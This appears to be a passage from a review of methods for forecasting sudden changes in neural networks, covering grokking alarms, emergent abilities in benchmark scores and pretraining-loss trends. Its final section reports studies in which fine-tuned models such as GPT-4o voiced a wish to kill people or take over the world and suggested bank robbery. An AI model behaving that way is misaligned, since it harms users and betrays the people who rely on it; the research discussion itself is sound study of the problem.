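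The defect could rise without grokking because its formula divides by the gradients, so it grows as they shrink. For example, a network might have one weight, *x*, and two batches whose losses are (x − 0.05)²/2 and (x + 0.05)²/2. The curvature is 1 everywhere, yet the defect rises from 0.1 to 40 as training moves *x* from 1 to 0, which is enough to set off the alarm. Gradients also shrink when a network finishes memorising its training examples, which by definition happens before grokking, so the alarm may partly mark the end of memorisation. Comparing its timing with the step at which training accuracy reaches 100 per cent would help to settle this.

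Xu's best argument that the defect helps cause grokking comes from interventions. On the Dyck task, a single push in the direction identified by the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. Removing the part of each gradient that lay outside the network's main directions of movement delayed it to about step 4,500. The other tasks give weaker support. The same push stopped the SCAN network from grokking within the time allowed, and pushes of this kind made no difference in modular arithmetic. Removing that part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on every task, but removing part of the gradient might slow almost any kind of learning. Even if the defect does help cause grokking, a developer couldn't use that fact alone to predict how long after the alarm the change will come.

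### An alarm based on how well classes separate

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at the network's internal activity instead of its gradients. In modular addition, each possible answer is a class. Golwala takes the activity just before the output layer and finds the centre of each class. The ratio, whose name is short for inter/intra-class distance ratio, is

ILDR = average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre

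The ratio is low when the classes form scattered, overlapping clouds, and it rises as they tighten into clusters. The alarm sounds when the ratio has risen 2.5-fold, which would happen if every cloud shrank to 63 per cent of its width while the centres stayed in place.

Golwala chose this threshold on one run and kept it fixed for all the experiments. The ratio uses only held-out examples, so a network can't raise it just by memorising its training set. In eight runs of modular multiplication with different random starts, the alarm came before grokking every time, by 950 steps on average with a standard deviation of 250.

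The eight networks grokked at step 5,100 on average. A baseline forecast of step 5,100 for every run would have been wrong by 350 steps on average. Forecasting grokking 950 steps after each alarm would have cut the average error to about 210 steps. Both forecasts use averages from the same eight runs they are tested on, so these errors are slightly too low, but the alarm does appear to give some information about when an individual run will grok. There was no sign of this with Xu's alarm in the SCAN runs at the lower learning rate.

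The interval doesn't carry over to other tasks.

| Task | Step of the alarm | Step of grokking | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Modular multiplication, average of eight runs | 4,150 | 5,100 | 950 |
| Modular division | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Combining permutations of five items | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

On the permutation task, a developer who had learned the usual interval between alarm and grokking from the multiplication task would have expected grokking at about step 6,350, nearly 14,000 steps too early. The alarm also came sooner than on the division task, although grokking came much later. Golwala suggests that on harder tasks the internal clusters form long before the output layer can use them. If so, the ratio detects a stage in learning, and the time from that stage to grokking depends on the task.

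The permutation run also weakens Golwala's claim that the size of the weights is a lagging sign. In all eight multiplication runs, an alarm based on shrinking weights went off after grokking. On permutations, it went off at step 7,600, which was 12,600 steps before grokking and only 2,200 after the ILDR alarm. Golwala puts that last gap at roughly 7,000 steps, apparently by mistaking the rival signals' lead of 12,500 steps for the step at which they changed.

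The alarm also can't sound before step 3,000, because it compares the ratio with its value at that step, which was chosen to let early fluctuations settle. Xu's modular multiplication networks, which trained on half of the pairs instead of Golwala's 30 per cent, grokked at about step 2,600. A developer can't know in advance whether step 3,000 will fall after the early fluctuations and before the change.

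Golwala also changed the learning rate and weight decay when the alarm sounded, and could make grokking happen earlier or later. As with the lake where researchers stopped adding nutrients, the intervention might have worked even without the alarm. Making the same changes at randomly chosen steps would show whether the alarm's timing matters.

### Losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, start from the idea that a new ability affects many examples at once. They choose a set of probe examples, record the loss on each over a sliding window of training steps, and calculate the covariance of each pair of losses, which measures how much they rise and fall together. They call the table of covariances a 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a similar object in quantum chemistry.

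The matrix's eigenvalues give the strength of each independent pattern of joint movement. For two examples whose losses each have variance 1 and whose correlation is *r*, the eigenvalues are 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*. The two patterns are equally strong when the losses move independently (*r* = 0), but their strengths are 1.9 and 0.1 when *r* is 0.9. The warning signal, called the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of the eigenvalues. In this example it equals *r*², so it rises from 0 to 0.81. A companion measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns share the movement and, by the usual definition, falls from 2 to 1.1.

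This is the only one of the three alarms that comes with a proof. Hennick and Corlouer show that the signal gives early warning of second-order phase transitions through critical slowing down, but the proof covers only those transitions. In these transitions, the valley flattens completely and the state then changes continuously, as in the cusp when *a* = 0 and *b* rises through zero. The switch from pentagon to hexagon in the toy model of superposition doesn't meet this condition, and neither does Gning and Dohmatob's model of grokking, because its network is leaving an unstable state. Experiments therefore have to test whether the signal can warn of grokking in practice.

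Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on deep linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment (bad behaviour that spreads well beyond a narrow fine-tuning task), and report success in all four. These transitions were already known, so researchers could reproduce and locate them before checking where the signal rose. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) objects that Hennick and Corlouer give no lead time, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with a simpler signal.

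False alarms are possible. If a network is steadily improving at a skill, the losses on all the related examples will fall during the window, and this shared trend produces a high covariance even if nothing sudden is coming. The method can also miss a change, because one that affects none of the probe examples won't show up in the matrix. A random sample of sums is enough for grokking, but it's unclear which examples to include for an ability that nobody expects.

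### What a fair test needs

A test of an alarm for grokking must include runs that never grok, both to measure false alarms and to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested an alarm on 17 fresh modular-addition runs, of which five grokked. They track the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers for 100 training examples. Over each short window, they fit a simple linear rule for how these probabilities change. The alarm depends on the error of that fit compared with a baseline for the run.

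| Alarm sounds when the error reaches | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% |
| 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% |

Since 29 per cent of the runs grokked, an alarm from the loosest rule gives a developer almost no information about whether a run will grok. If Wang and colleagues had reported only the five grokking runs, this rule would have looked perfect, with a median lead of 1,774 steps. The middle rule, which they had chosen in advance, gave a median lead of 1,068 steps but caught no grokking in another set of runs.

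A run that has not grokked might still do so with more training. Wang and colleagues stopped training after 6,000 steps, while Yang's networks took 147,000 steps on average to grok at a low weight decay. Howe therefore separates runs that stopped too early from runs that cannot succeed, and deliberately creates some that cannot. For induction heads, Howe does this by training on text with no repetition or using a network with only one layer.

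Establishing a low false-alarm rate takes many such runs. If an alarm stays silent in all six control runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 control runs without an alarm, which is practical for networks that train in minutes.

Before looking at the test runs, the researcher should also fix the threshold, the definition of grokking and the rule for turning an alarm into a date. The rule can use only what a developer would know at the time. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a measure that diverged between grokking and non-grokking runs 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. The measure's average crosses a critical value of 1 at grokking, but only when researchers line up the runs by their grokking dates. Plotted against training time,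 the average shows no clear crossing, because networks of different sizes grok at very different times. Individual runs may still cross the value, so the measure could work as an alarm, but a test would have to score it run by run.

Finally, a new alarm should give better warning than the loss on held-out examples, which developers can easily measure. Accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong, so it can stay flat while the loss is already falling. Gning and Dohmatob's model shows how much warning the falling loss could give. The figures below are for ε = 0.01 with no weight decay, and give the held-out loss as a share of its level just after memorisation.

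| Training time | Held-out loss | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 51% | 55% |
| 3,500 | 23% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 6% | 84% |
| 4,250 | 3% | 95% |

An alarm triggered by a 10 per cent fall in held-out loss would sound at time 2,000, when accuracy is barely above chance and more than half of the wait remains. In a real network the loss might fall much later, so each task needs its own comparison. The comparison is particularly relevant to ILDR, which needs the same held-out examples and correct answers as this alarm.

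Howe tested several grokking alarms this way, using 466 runs on modular arithmetic and on recognising handwritten digits. One alarm that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on the digits, about 60 per cent of the delay. It failed when Howe changed the training method so that the size of the weights no longer tracked progress. Another alarm, which needed no labelled data, at first gave a lead of 34,200 steps. On fresh runs it raised false alarms, and it was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training method. In arithmetic runs where networks built much of the right structure but could not generalise, no alarm kept its false-alarm rate to 5 per cent.

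The same approach worked much better for induction heads. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starts, and the ability to copy repeated text appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a head began attending to the previous token, which is the first half of the induction mechanism, and copying followed 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe then kept the same interval to predict when copying would appear in ten runs of a wider network and ten runs on a new artificial language. Copying appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of the 20 runs. A threshold on the training loss ranked the original 30 runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

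Howe also tried to break the rule by designing a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The alarm went off in all ten runs on this language in which Howe had made induction impossible. An alarm that also required a slight early improvement in copying did not go off in any of these runs, or in ten similar runs on the simpler language. With no false alarms in twenty runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

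Changing the learning rate or batch size altered the interval of about 975 steps, but across 80 runs copying consistently appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. A developer can apply this rule as soon as the alarm sounds, whereas Xu's law needs the step at which grokking occurs as an input. If the alarm sounds at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800 based on limits Howe fixed in advance. In all five runs at a new learning rate, copying appeared within the forecast range. But Howe could build the alarm only because earlier researchers had analyzed trained networks and found which attention head forms first. The runs also used two-layer networks and artificial languages.

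## Jumps in benchmark scores as models grow

Howe's rule for copying predicts a change within one training run. Developers also see sudden gains between finished models, when a larger model succeeds at a task where smaller ones did no better than chance. Here the control parameter is scale, which usually means the number of weights or the amount of computation used for training. Developers choose the scale, so Guckenheimer's objection to treating time as a control doesn't apply.

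However, a larger model usually starts from fresh random weights and has no earlier state to stay in, so a plot of scores against size can't show hysteresis. Researchers can still look for two peaks in the distribution of scores by training many copies at each size from different random starts. Few researchers can afford this for large models, and most published curves have only one model per size.

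### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Performance stays near chance until models reach a critical scale, then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from small models would not have predicted the ability. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues documented more than 100 such abilities. One was arithmetic prompted with a few worked examples, which appeared in a model with 13 billion weights trained using about 2.3 × 10²² calculations. The threshold could lie anywhere between the scale of that model and that of the next smaller one.

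In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring rule creates the jumps. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides on their paper, summarises their argument that the probability of getting each token right improves as models grow, and that scores that follow this probability closely show no jump.

The effect is stronger when an answer has ten tokens that must all be right than in the five-digit example from the first section. As accuracy per token rises from 0.70 to 0.90 to 0.97, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 35 to 74 per cent. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, only about one answer in a thousand is correct, so a model would most likely score zero on a 200-question test.

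The argument also suggests that a developer could forecast a larger model's score by measuring per-token accuracy in small models, extending the trend to the larger size and raising the result to the tenth power. The last step magnifies small errors. If the developer predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.90 and the true value is 0.93, the model will score 48 per cent instead of the predicted 35.

But partial credit doesn't remove every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer and colleagues' own finding that 8 per cent of the tasks with sharp breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained emergent. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice tests by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and still saw a flat stretch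 followed by a rise. They also point out that in many practical settings the score that matters has its own threshold. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run.

A flat score can also hide two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that as models grow, accuracy on hard questions falls and then rises, while accuracy on easy ones rises, dips and then rises steadily. If a test has equal numbers of each, and accuracy goes from 40 to 50 per cent on the easy questions but from 25 to 15 per cent on the hard ones, the overall score stays at 32.5 per cent. The overall score starts to rise sharply when accuracy on the easy questions recovers from its dip. Wu and Lo therefore group questions by difficulty to forecast the threshold at which this rise begins and the scores beyond it.

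### Forecasts from fine-tuned models

Snell and colleagues try to predict the point at which better models will start to succeed at a task, using only models that score at chance on it. A developer might need to make such a forecast. Snell and colleagues measure scale by pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike.

Their method relies on fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a task starts to improve at a higher loss, meaning at a weaker stage, than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves this point further. The score follows

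score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, B is the score before the rise, and A is the slope after it. With D fine-tuning examples, the threshold is

E = k(ln D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fit k, α and C to small models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold without fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning data acts as a second control parameter. Someone could similarly use Zeeman's rubber-band toy by marking the part of the diamond's edge they can reach and extending the curve.

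The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion weights and held back the models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the training compute of the first model that had the ability with that of the best model used in the forecast.

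| Test | What it asks | Ratio of computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 1.9 |

These forecasts could have failed, and some of the earlier ones did. On GSM8K, one failed forecast came between two successful ones, so a developer would not have known which to trust. Three of the small GSM8K checkpoints were also slightly past the true threshold, although they scored below 3 per cent and would have looked like failures at the time.

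An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues estimate that lowering the loss of the largest LLaMA 2 model by 0.15 nats would take 4.6 times as many weights. On the same scaling curve, lowering it by 0.1 nats would take two to three times as many. Snell and colleagues compare several versions of their formula with each other, but not with a simple guess, such as that the ability will appear soon after the best checkpoint available. That guess might also be within 0.1 nats when the checkpoint is close to the threshold.

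All four abilities were also already known to appear in the larger models, so the test can't measure how often the method would forecast an ability that never appears. Studies of lakes that had already collapsed have the same limitation. A fair test would include tasks on which the larger models still fail.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer. On APPS, a hard programming test, every LLaMA 2 model solved less than 0.2 per cent of problems at the first attempt. They predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they couldn't check the prediction.

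Forecasting is much easier once small models show some ability. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead in computation with OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's scores, which used models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI could extend an existing trend, while Snell and colleagues had to predict a jump from models that had not yet reached it.

### One size, two outcomes

Zhao and colleagues trained the many copies of each model needed to test for two peaks. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. They trained 200 copies at each size, differing only in the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data.

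No copy of the smallest networks could do the longer sums. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some copies did very well while others failed. As the networks grew further, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

For example, if successful copies of a model score 90 per cent, failed copies score 5 per cent, and the share that succeed rises from 40 to 60 per cent as models grow, the average score rises from 39 to 56 per cent while the most common score jumps from 5 to 90. A researcher who trains only one model at each size might see the jump at almost any size in this range, or see the score rise and then fall.

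The copies still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which gives partial credit. They had also trained every copy until it stopped improving on the training data. This makes it less likely that the failed copies just needed more training, though grokking shows that a network can still change after that point.

In a second experiment, closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around the 25 per cent expected from guessing, or better.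 The jump therefore came mostly from learning to give valid answers, and much less from knowing the subjects. The distribution of the copies' losses on the training text had a single smooth peak, so a developer watching only that loss would have seen no sign of two groups.

These experiments describe results at each model size without forecasting a held-out size, so there is no forecast error or baseline to judge. But they imply that near the jump, a developer should predict the chance that a new model will have the ability, much as with noise-driven jumps between valleys. One large training run can't show whether a forecast of 70 per cent was right, so researchers would have to score such forecasts over many abilities.

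The rare early successes could serve as a warning, because they show that a network of that size can learn the task. But if 5 per cent of copies succeed, a developer must train 59 copies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Resetting only the top layers of a trained model takes less compute, but it leaves out any variation that comes from the rest of pretraining.

### Two claims of a phase transition

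*Phase-Transitional Scaling* treats some emergent abilities as phase transitions. It describes the score as an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, a threshold that sets where the score rises and a sharpness that sets how steeply it rises. Across 12 abilities, the S-curve did better in 47 of 48 comparisons. Its predictions outside the fitted data were four times as accurate as those of a power law.

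As with loss curves during training, an S-shape is weak evidence of a phase transition. A score that requires ten correct tokens also roughly follows an S-curve. A power law is also an easy alternative to beat, since it doesn't have a flat stretch, a rise and a ceiling. The paper reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto one another, and that this collapse explains 94 per cent of the variation. But shifting each S-curve by its own threshold and stretching it by its own sharpness would make almost any set line up.

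A useful forecast has to locate the threshold using only models that are still below it, and a fitted S-curve does this badly. Suppose the true threshold, the size at which a model gets half the questions right, is 100 billion weights, and the odds of a correct answer rise 55-fold with each tenfold increase in size. A model with 10 billion weights then scores 1.8 per cent, and one with 1 billion scores 0.03 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, the smaller model will probably get none right, so there is no usable slope to extrapolate. If it gets one right, the curve through the two scores puts the threshold at about 240 billion weights.

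The paper's most promising result for forecasting is that the complexity of the data explains 89 per cent of the variation in thresholds. A researcher who could measure this complexity for a new task might estimate the threshold before any model had learned the task. The unexplained 11 per cent still limits the accuracy of such estimates. If thresholds typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, the estimates would typically miss by a factor of about two, even for the abilities used in the fit.

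The second claim, about honesty, comes from *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), which compares scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, with scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Amin argues that gains in reasoning come with losses in truthfulness below a critical model size, and that the two improve together above it. Amin measures this relationship with a coupling, defined as the change in the TruthfulQA score from one model size to the next divided by the change in the HellaSwag score.

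A coupling can change sign without a phase transition. If truthfulness falls and then rises smoothly as models grow, the coupling passes through zero where truthfulness is lowest, and nothing jumps. Earlier researchers had described this U-shaped curve. In Amin's own formula, the coupling is linear in the logarithm of model size, so it crosses zero without a break.

The critical size also varies too much between families to give a general forecast. Amin puts it at 3.5 billion weights for the Pythia family, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Estimates for other families range from 0.12 billion to 7 billion, and two families, Phi and Qwen3, show no change of sign. Amin attributes these exceptions to carefully selected training data and counts Qwen3 as a confirmed prediction. Amin does say that a family of at least five models between 0.1 and 10 billion weights with no change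 of sign would weaken the claim, but the exception for selected data makes the claim hard to refute this way. Zeeman had a similar way out, because he could switch to the butterfly model when his cusp model of war ruled out a compromise.

Another supposed confirmation is partly circular. Amin reports that OLMo, an independently trained model family, lies exactly on the predicted boundary at 1 billion weights, but the boundary's position was calibrated on OLMo's own scores. The Pythia result is also puzzling, because the correlation between the two scores is −0.989 across all eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. This is hard to reconcile with the scores starting to rise together above 3.5 billion weights.

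Amin also looked for signs of the transition in the size of the loss gradient, using six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The gradient dips only in the model with 1 billion weights, where it is 37 per cent below its trend across the models. Amin takes this as consistent with critical slowing down. But all six models are smaller than the lower end of the interval for Pythia's critical size. Amin calls the dip "partly architectural", because that model has 16 layers and the next smaller and larger models have 24. The size of the gradient in a finished model also doesn't measure how quickly the model recovers from a disturbance.

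Amin's best forecast, which doesn't concern the transition, used equations fitted to how five benchmark scores change with model size. The equations predicted the scores of three LLaMA 2 models with an average error of 5.6 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for a quadratic curve. The main text says that the equations came from Pythia alone, but a figure caption describes a fit to Pythia and the first LLaMA family. If the fit included LLaMA, a better baseline would be to assume that each new model scores the same as its predecessor of similar size. Amin reports no critical size above 7 billion weights for other families, and all three test models are at least that large, so they provide little evidence about the change of sign. Amin places the largest of them in a second transition, which the equations don't model, and acknowledges that the equations fail across transitions. A companion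 paper lists seven dated predictions, which will provide a fairer test.

### Scores and loss in 2026

The largest recent jump in scores on a well-known benchmark was on ARC-AGI-3, in which AI systems must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. These two figures don't form a scaling curve, because successive commercial models differ in data, reinforcement learning and use of computation as well as in size.

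To forecast this rise, someone would have needed to predict the threshold for the test and when developers would cross it. Transition models that take size or loss as input can't predict when. Researchers could have tried to find the threshold with Snell and colleagues' method, by fine-tuning the models available in March on similar environments. Nobody appears to have published such a forecast before the scores rose.

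Pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict unseen text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure as a shared basis for safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

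This is a change of slope, not a jump, and METR located it after it happened. None of the transition models in this section gave a reason to expect it. Snell and colleagues treat loss as a known input, and Amin says it follows a smooth power law with no transition. The fitted line can be tested over the next year, when the loss should fall by 0.156 at the new rate, or by 0.022 if the old rate returns.

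A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If this caused the change, predicting it would have required knowing about OpenAI's projects rather than about a critical point in model size.

Researchers have also dated accelerations in hindsight. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places one around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Progress sped up on three of its four measures but fitted a single straight line on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. According to a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The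 comment suggests that each change came as the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If a critical scale were responsible instead, the two changes should have come at a similar loss or amount of computation, which the companies could check from their records.

Loss also doesn't fully predict what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a recent break that does not appear in two broad indices of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

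The pretraining loss at which an ability appears can rise as training methods improve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). A forecaster would therefore have to keep refitting Snell and colleagues' thresholds.

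This matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf and agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. If developers set a limit just above the loss at which a dangerous ability first appeared, a model a year later could have that ability without ever crossing the limit.

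## Emergent misalignment and sudden changes in goals

Training can change how a model behaves without giving it any new ability. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with hidden security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the resulting model also expressed a willingness to kill people and an aim of taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

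Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

### Conduct and goals

Researchers can measure a model's behavior but have to infer its goals. Wang and colleagues gave their models 44 prompts and had another model grade the answers for malicious intent and for illegal or unethical suggestions. A suggestion to rob a bank counts as misaligned whether it comes from a lasting aim to cause harm, an imitation of a fictional villain or a habit of giving bad advice. To show that a model's goal had changed, researchers would have to find it pursuing the same end in many different situations,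 by whatever means each one allowed.

The evidence so far fits a model imitating a character better than one pursuing a lasting goal. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One of the features whose activity increased most responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models misbehave less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies them. The change was also easy to undo, since 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code removed almost all misaligned answers.

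Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect, although the same models gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A model whose goal was to hurt people would presumably help with harmful requests too.

The scoring can make a gradual change in behaviour look sudden. Rao and colleagues count a coherent answer as misaligned if the grading model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily from 90 to 30. When the average is halfway down, at 60, only 2 per cent of answers count as misaligned. The share is 16 per cent at an average of 45 and 50 per cent at 30, so most of the increase comes in the last quarter of the fall.

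The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues' best-known result, a misalignment rate of 20 per cent, came from eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards to show interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

### How abrupt is the change?

The main evidence for an abrupt change comes from Edward Turner and colleagues, who reproduced emergent misalignment in 2025 using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In the simplest version, rank 1, the addition can push a layer's output in only one direction, which researchers can track step by step through training. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, reports that the direction for misalignment formed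 within a narrow window of steps and that the change showed in both the trained weights and the models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent.

Rao and colleagues describe how to find such a window. At each step, they measure the displacements from the trained direction's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of the angle between these displacements is −1 if the direction is moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and 1 if it doubles back. A sudden turn therefore appears as a peak, but the cosine can only be computed five steps later.

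A peak can also appear without a turn. When learning slows down, most of the remaining movement comes from the randomness of the batches. Two independent random displacements in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so the cosine rises from −1 towards 0. Rao and colleagues limit this problem by leaving out steps with very small movements.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. The model became misaligned, and the cosine peaked near step 200. But the peak didn't match the change in the model's answers, and it didn't recur when they misaligned the model a second time. These results are weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues than they first seem, because the peak came from a rank-1 addition, while the misalignment scores cited for comparison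 appear to come from a larger one.

Rao and colleagues also trained a model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. The training data are a real control parameter, and at first the results looked like hysteresis. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again, so the apparent hysteresis had come from the difference in length.

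Other results point to steadier growth. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss added the same amount of misalignment. If the loss drops quickly at the start of fine-tuning, misalignment will rise steeply when plotted against the training step, even though it rises steadily when plotted against the loss.

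Zhang and colleagues also looked for something like a second valley, a solution that fitted the data equally well without broad misalignment. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but no run was much better aligned than another with a similar loss.

In some models, misalignment appears late in fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both runs. Each run lasted 40 steps, and the table shows the last checkpoint in each of these two models' runs where the difference was not significant.

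| Model | Run | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75% |

Stopping at these steps would have avoided the misalignment with a modest loss of coding skill. But a developer who used Qwen3's first run to decide when to stop the second would have stopped 12 steps too late. The measured onset also depends on the number of answers tested. Each model gave 720, and with more, a smaller difference would have been significant, so the onset would have been detected earlier.

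Both models in the table have more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest on this basis that misalignment requires a certain capacity. That size can't be a general threshold, since Turner and colleagues misaligned far smaller models using other data. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment spreads more readily when the fine-tuning and test prompts have a similar structure, and that the mix of pretraining data also affects it. A threshold measured with one dataset is therefore a poor forecast of the threshold for another.

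### Signals that come before the behaviour

In 2025 Arnold and Lörch tracked emergent misalignment with order parameters written in plain English, each measuring a recognisable aspect of the model's answers. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour and was the last aspect to degrade, after style and persona. Truong reports that the behaviour changed well after the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) peaked.

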